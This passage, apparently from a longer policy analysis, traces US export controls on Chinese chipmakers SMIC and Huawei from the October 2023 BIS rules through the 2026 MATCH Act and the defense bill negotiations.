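BIS did not apply the 0% level to machines from countries with equivalent controls, so the Dutch government could regain authority over the sales by adding the machines to its own list. BIS also limited the 0% level to machines for factories making advanced chips, which for logic meant 16 or 14 nanometers and below. SMIC could therefore still order an NXT:1980Di for a 28nm line, even though the same machine can help make 7nm chips.

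BIS left it to sellers to check how customers would use the machines. According to Rhodium Group, sellers had to verify that none of the items would go to advanced production, which is difficult at a site with several production lines. BIS also published new "red flags" for sellers to look for, including a customer advertising that it could make advanced chips. Rhodium Group thought companies would have to consider products such as the Kirin 9000S, and it doubted that Chinese chipmakers could easily get parts and repairs for the DUV machines they already owned. However, BIS said it wanted to avoid restricting repairs at factories making older chips.

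Rhodium Group expected critics to say that BIS had set its threshold at the wrong node. Any competent chipmaker can reach 14nm, and even 7nm, with DUV machines, so a ban that starts at 16 or 14nm is bound to have gaps. A 5nm threshold would have been easier to defend because production at that level depends more clearly on EUV machines, but it would have let SMIC keep making chips like the one in the Mate 60 Pro. To prevent that, BIS had to restrict DUV machines, despite the gaps and the dispute with the Dutch.

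The other two rules dealt with AI chips. BIS dropped data-transfer speed as a test, going further than Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had asked in July. It now restricted data-center chips that scored at least 4,800 for total processing performance, or at least 1,600 if they also had a performance density (performance per square millimeter) of 5.92 or more. It also put two Chinese AI-chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List with their subsidiaries (13 entities in all) and required foundries to get a license before sending them chips. Those designers had relied on foreign foundries such as TSMC, so the rules gave them a reason to turn to SMIC, which made the limits on SMIC's tools more important.

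### How the rules compared with the demands

McCaul and Gallagher got their update 11 days after they asked Sullivan for it, but BIS issued the tool and chip rules as interim rules rather than the final ones they wanted. BIS took public comments on the tool rule until December 18. It expressed concern about cloud computing but only asked for comments, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023).

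The package contained no blocking sanctions, no policy of denial for either company and no FDPR for SMIC. BIS added new companies to the Entity List but did not change SMIC's entry, including the "uniquely required" test that McCaul had criticized since 2020. The 0% de minimis level came closest to what the lawmakers wanted, because it applied to foreign-made machines without requiring an ally's agreement. An FDPR for SMIC could have covered many more kinds of tools and extended to SMIC's older factories.

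BIS did not announce that it had revoked any licenses for the two companies, either. In a joint statement that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) published in early December, Gallagher, McCaul and Elise Stefanik, another House Republican leader, still listed revoking Huawei's licenses and cutting SMIC off from US technology among the steps Commerce had yet to take.

McCaul nevertheless welcomed the October rules on the day they came out. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023), he said they "move the ball forward" but called for "continued vigilance" against workarounds. He discussed only AI chips, not SMIC, Huawei or chipmaking tools. Gallagher had been more concerned with enforcement than with the wording of the rules. In his anniversary video, which the House Select Committee on the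 Chinese Communist Party published, he had praised the October 2022 rules themselves as a signature achievement of Biden's.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected for different reasons. It warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" would push foreign customers to other suppliers, and asked the administration to coordinate more closely with allies. China protested on October 18 and promised to take "all necessary measures" (Associated Press, *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls*, 2023).

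### Did the phone cause the update?

BIS had begun work on the October 2023 rules well before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, so their release exactly seven weeks after the launch does not show that the phone caused them. Like the new rules, the October 2022 rules were interim, and BIS had 43 public comments to answer on the tool controls and related provisions. According to CSIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association was already urging restraint in July 2023, in response to rumors of new controls. On August 1, four weeks before the launch, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS would update the rules in the coming months.

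Nvidia's chip sales to China are enough to explain the new AI-chip thresholds, even without the Mate 60 Pro. After the 2022 rules barred its best AI chips from China, the company designed the A800 and H800 to stay just under the limits. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government had failed to foresee this and took until October 2023 to respond. In the meantime, China bought large numbers of H800s, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

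The evidence that the phone influenced the rules is stronger for lithography. Rhodium Group thinks the wider overlay band reflects American concern about China's progress with DUV machines, citing the Kirin 9000S as an example. The warning sign about customers advertising advanced production also fits SMIC's situation well. Claiming authority over Dutch machines risked a dispute with an ally, a risk the administration could more easily justify once a chip made with DUV machines was on sale.

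Even so, BIS could have reached the same decision without the phone. The Netherlands had announced its limit in June, so American officials had most of the summer to conclude that it let too many machines through. BIS publicly explained the tool rule as a response to China's military modernization in general. It probably would have issued an update in the fall of 2023 anyway, though the phone may have strengthened the lithography provisions.

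### The dispute over money

Raimondo blamed much of what BIS was not doing on a lack of money. At the Reagan National Defense Forum on December 2, she said that members of both parties constantly called to ask why she wasn't controlling more AI and semiconductor technology (The Washington Times, 2023). She agreed with them, but said BIS's budget was only $200 million, which she compared to the cost of "a few fighter jets" (Fortune, 2023). She told Defense News (2023) that BIS had the same budget and staff numbers as ten years earlier but twice as many license requests. Commerce also had to consult Defense Department experts on technical questions.

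Her account of the budget is hard to reconcile with Moran's reminder to her in October that Congress had given BIS a "significant funding boost" for fiscal year 2023. Gallagher, Stefanik and McCaul had a different objection. They argued that revoking Huawei's licenses, cutting off SMIC, or listing subsidiaries of BGI, a Chinese genetics company, and Inspur, a server maker, was "not a matter of money, but political will". They said Commerce would have to reform BIS before they would agree to work with her on more funding.

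The lawmakers were right about the licenses, since BIS can revoke one by sending a letter, and a policy of denial would take less staff time than judging each application on its merits. Raimondo's argument is stronger on enforcement. Someone has to find out whether a machine sold for a 28nm line is making 7nm chips, or whether a buyer in another country is a front for SMIC, and a complete ban would make smuggling more attractive. The October rules added to that work by regulating some lithography machines according to how a factory uses them.

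## License revocations and tighter limits on SMIC and Huawei since 2024

Late in 2023, without issuing a new rule, the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to American suppliers suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South, the company's most advanced plant, Reuters reported in February 2024. At least one supplier, Entegris, stopped shipments of materials and parts worth millions of dollars. Chip plants continuously use up filters, chemicals and spare parts, so losing these supplies can hurt a plant sooner than being unable to buy another machine. The letters met part of lawmakers' demands on SMIC, but only for one plant.

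In April 2024 Senator Rubio and Representative Stefanik urged Raimondo to revoke every license to supply Huawei after the company put an Intel Core Ultra 9 processor in its new MateBook X Pro laptop. They argued that the processor's AI features would help China and its military "race ahead in AI", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Revoking Huawei’s Export Licenses*. That was an exaggeration, because a laptop processor is no substitute for the data-center chips that BIS had already restricted. They had a stronger case in objecting that, five years after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, the company could still buy one of Intel's newest processors under a license from 2020.

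On May 7, 2024, Commerce immediately revoked some of Intel's licenses and Qualcomm's permission to sell Huawei 4G and Wi-Fi chips. Nobody published the value of the lost licenses. Intel told investors that its quarterly revenue would still be within its forecast of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, but below the midpoint, which suggests a loss of at most about $500 million that quarter. Qualcomm had already warned that its chip sales to Huawei would soon end. Huawei no longer needed Qualcomm's processors for phones like the Mate 60 Pro, because SMIC was making Huawei's own processors.

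The revocations came almost eight months after the House chairs demanded them. Any licenses from 2020 probably had only months left on their four-year terms. Reuters reported in July that BIS had revoked eight Huawei licenses since January, well short of the complete cutoff the lawmakers wanted.

### Control by plant and the December 2024 rules

The debate over SMIC shifted to which of its plants BIS should restrict. In a November 4, 2024 letter to Estevez, McCaul (2024) pointed out that BIS could refuse a sale to SMIC South and then approve the same items for another SMIC plant connected to it by a "wafer bridge", which lets the company move wafers easily between buildings.

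If the unrestricted plant needed 100 replacement parts a year for its etching machines, and SMIC South used the same part, the unrestricted plant could order 120 and send 20 to SMIC South. The supplier would see a plausible order from a licensed buyer. SMIC could also send wafers across the bridge, have a machine in the unrestricted building perform one step on an advanced chip, and then bring them back. McCaul added that Chinese law lets the government compel a transfer even if it violates US law, and that Chinese limits on due diligence leave exporters and BIS with almost no way to check.

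He called on BIS to inspect all of SMIC's plants in China immediately. If China refused a full audit, he wanted BIS to pause every SMIC license until officials could certify to Congress that nobody was diverting licensed goods. This was milder than the revocation he had demanded in 2023, but the practical difference was probably small because China was unlikely to open SMIC's plants and books to American inspectors.

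McCaul also called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun", arguing that the plant couldn't have got the tools and parts it needed if SMIC had obeyed its licenses. But the progress doesn't prove a violation, because SMIC could lawfully buy the machines for 7nm chips before October 2022, as CSIS had found, and Dutch and Japanese firms could still service the machines they had made. His argument is stronger for spare parts for American machines, since any stockpile from 2022 would be running down.

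Four weeks later, on December 2, BIS added more than 100 Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. It also created an FDPR for chipmaking tools going to selected companies on the list, including parts of SMIC. The rule covered tools from places such as Singapore and Malaysia but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. This gave McCaul a limited version of the FDPR he had sought since 2020.

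John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the Select Committee on China, objected two days later. In a letter that Bloomberg reported, he told Raimondo that the rules effectively barred all sales to SMIC's plant in Beijing but allowed case-by-case sales of certain items to SMIC in Shanghai. SMIC South is also in Shanghai, so BIS could still approve sales in the city where McCaul's warning about diversion applied most directly.

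Moolenaar found the same uneven treatment of three chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS applied a presumption of denial to Qingdao Si'En but allowed case-by-case review of some technology for SwaySure and Shenzhen Pensun. "There is no national security justification for these loopholes," he wrote. He also asked Commerce to preserve its records so that the incoming Trump administration could look for other loopholes. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on his committee, was satisfied with the targeted approach and thought it would damage China's ability to make advanced chips.

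There are reasonable arguments for controlling SMIC plant by plant, although BIS did not give them in reply to Moolenaar. This approach avoids some of the commercial costs of a full cutoff, and allies are more likely to support restrictions on a plant that makes advanced chips than on a whole company. A plant that still depends on American suppliers also risks losing them if it breaks its license terms, and the suppliers' engineers can see what happens there. But these arguments depend on the plants being separate. BIS could have treated buildings joined by a wafer bridge as one plant without cutting off all of SMIC.

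### Subsidiaries and rented AI chips

The lawmakers had also wanted automatic coverage of subsidiaries, and in 2025 they briefly got it. On September 29, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed firms together owned at least 50%. If Huawei owned 30% of a supplier and SMIC owned 25%, the rule would apply to the supplier. Huawei could no longer avoid the controls by setting up a new subsidiary that BIS had not yet listed. But the rule would not have covered former subsidiaries such as Honor.

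BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, for a year from November 10, 2025, under a trade truce in which China postponed new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. For lawmakers who wanted permanent controls, the suspension showed the weakness of leaving controls to the executive branch, which can give up its own rules in a negotiation.

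On November 16, 2026, Commerce acted on McCaul and Gallagher's October 2023 request to limit cloud computing, which let Chinese firms rent time on chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. The new rule aims to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted parties from using advanced American AI chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called it "an important step". The rule does not cover SMIC's machines, but it could bring SMIC more business, since Chinese firms that lose access to rented Nvidia chips have more reason to buy Huawei's.

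### How the MATCH Act would work

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS had not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024, after updating them every year under Biden. Congress therefore tried to write controls into law. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on April 2, 2026, with five cosponsors from each party. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the Senate version, and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cosponsored it. The September 2023 letter had lacked such bipartisan support.

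The original U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) combined two kinds of control. One kind, countrywide controls, would have kept certain tools out of China, except at plants that foreign companies already owned and ran there. These tools included every DUV immersion machine "regardless of overlay", so SMIC could no longer have ordered the older ones for its 28nm lines.

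The second set of controls applied to nearly everything that certain plants might buy, including any foreign product containing a chip presumably designed or made with US technology. It covered every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong (another Chinese contract chipmaker), the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker. SMIC's 28nm plants would have faced the same terms as SMIC South, so BIS would no longer have had to worry about what crossed a wafer bridge.

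The text also covered plants that these companies had "ever" owned, which would have included businesses that Huawei had sold. Another clause covered any company with a joint research agreement with one of the named firms, and it was not limited to plants in China. Read literally, that clause could have applied to a European company's factory in Europe because of a research project with Huawei.

The bill would have banned servicing at all these plants, which it defined to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates and training, whether in person or remote. ChinaTalk explains that American toolmakers already could not service machines at China's advanced plants, but ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still could, and kept full-time staff there.

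The bill gave officials 60 days to list the tools and plants. They would meanwhile ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, officials would have to certify that all of those countries had done so, or tell Congress which had not. Commerce would then impose the controls on tools from those that had not, either directly or by restricting the American components inside them. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps.

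### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) differs from the House version in ways that could matter, although ChinaTalk considers the two identical in substance, with the Senate more interested in offering allies incentives. The House bill would expire after five years, while the Senate bill has no expiry date. Under the House bill, American controls follow unless officials certify that all the allies have complied. Under the Senate bill, they follow only after officials certify that diplomacy with a particular country has failed and that more delay would harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could do so more easily under the Senate bill, by declining to make that certification.

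Baumgartner's allies in the House softened the bill within three weeks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the original text, amended the replacement, and approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The new text dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an April 16 draft left DUV immersion machines as the only tools under an explicit countrywide ban.

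The revision also narrowed the list of plants. Freifeld of Reuters reported that the bill still stopped foreign firms from selling to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, but only for plants that Washington already barred from using American tools. She did not list Huawei or Hua Hong. By her account, the House had gone back to restricting sales plant by plant, and the main change for SMIC would be that Dutch and Japanese suppliers had to follow the American list.

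| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House committee text, April 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC plants covered | All | All | Those already barred from American tools |
| Servicing at those plants | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | License required, no policy of denial |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

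The committee's base text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), also replaced the policy of denial for sales with a presumption of denial. It added a clause stating that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. The drafters probably wanted to protect American toolmakers from restrictions that their foreign rivals could avoid, but officials could cite the clause as a reason not to act when an ally refused to adopt matching controls.

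### Objections from Europe and China

The Dutch government called the MATCH Act an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said allies should settle export controls by consultation, not unilaterally. 葉 (2026) reports both objections in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, along with JPMorgan's estimate that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML gets about 20% of its sales from China, so if that share held, a 10% cut would equal about half its Chinese sales.

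China objected to the whole approach. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Ricketts replied that the existing controls were a "patchwork" that China got around with front companies, and that stricter American rules put American firms last. His office said in its summary of the bill, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), that allied companies were filling orders that American toolmakers had to refuse. The sponsors also stressed that the bill put diplomacy first. The sponsors have a good case on servicing, because after years of negotiation ASML and Tokyo Electron could still do work in Chinese plants that American companies could not.

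ChinaTalk compares the plan with Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. A repeat is less likely because the Dutch and Japanese have been negotiating over chip tools for years, so the demand is no surprise, and they have already accepted some American jurisdiction over those tools. The pipeline also mattered to Europe's energy security, whereas tool sales to China matter mainly to a few companies.

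Experts disagree about how much a servicing ban would hurt SMIC. Some told ChinaTalk that the machines could become unusable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and Chinese plants could employ them instead. Replacement parts would be harder to find, particularly the lasers in DUV machines, although a Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, might eventually provide those. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are not, and losing ASML's machines could stop China's advanced chipmaking for years. SMIC already owns many of the tools in the bill, so Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, exaggerated when he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China "can't make their own chips" without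 them.

### The annual defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. In June 2026 Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act, still with a 240-day deadline, to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). There were reports by mid-July that the Senate version would include the act, along with two bills on AI chips. By October 15 the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

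The last major obstacle was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On December 3 he endorsed the three bills, which Politico called "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. The compromise gives allies 150 days, as in the original bills, but like the House committee's version, it requires licenses for servicing instead of banning it. BIS would therefore still decide how much help ASML could give SMIC.

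As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 to match the American controls. Whether those controls cover SMIC's older plants depends on how the final text defines a covered plant.
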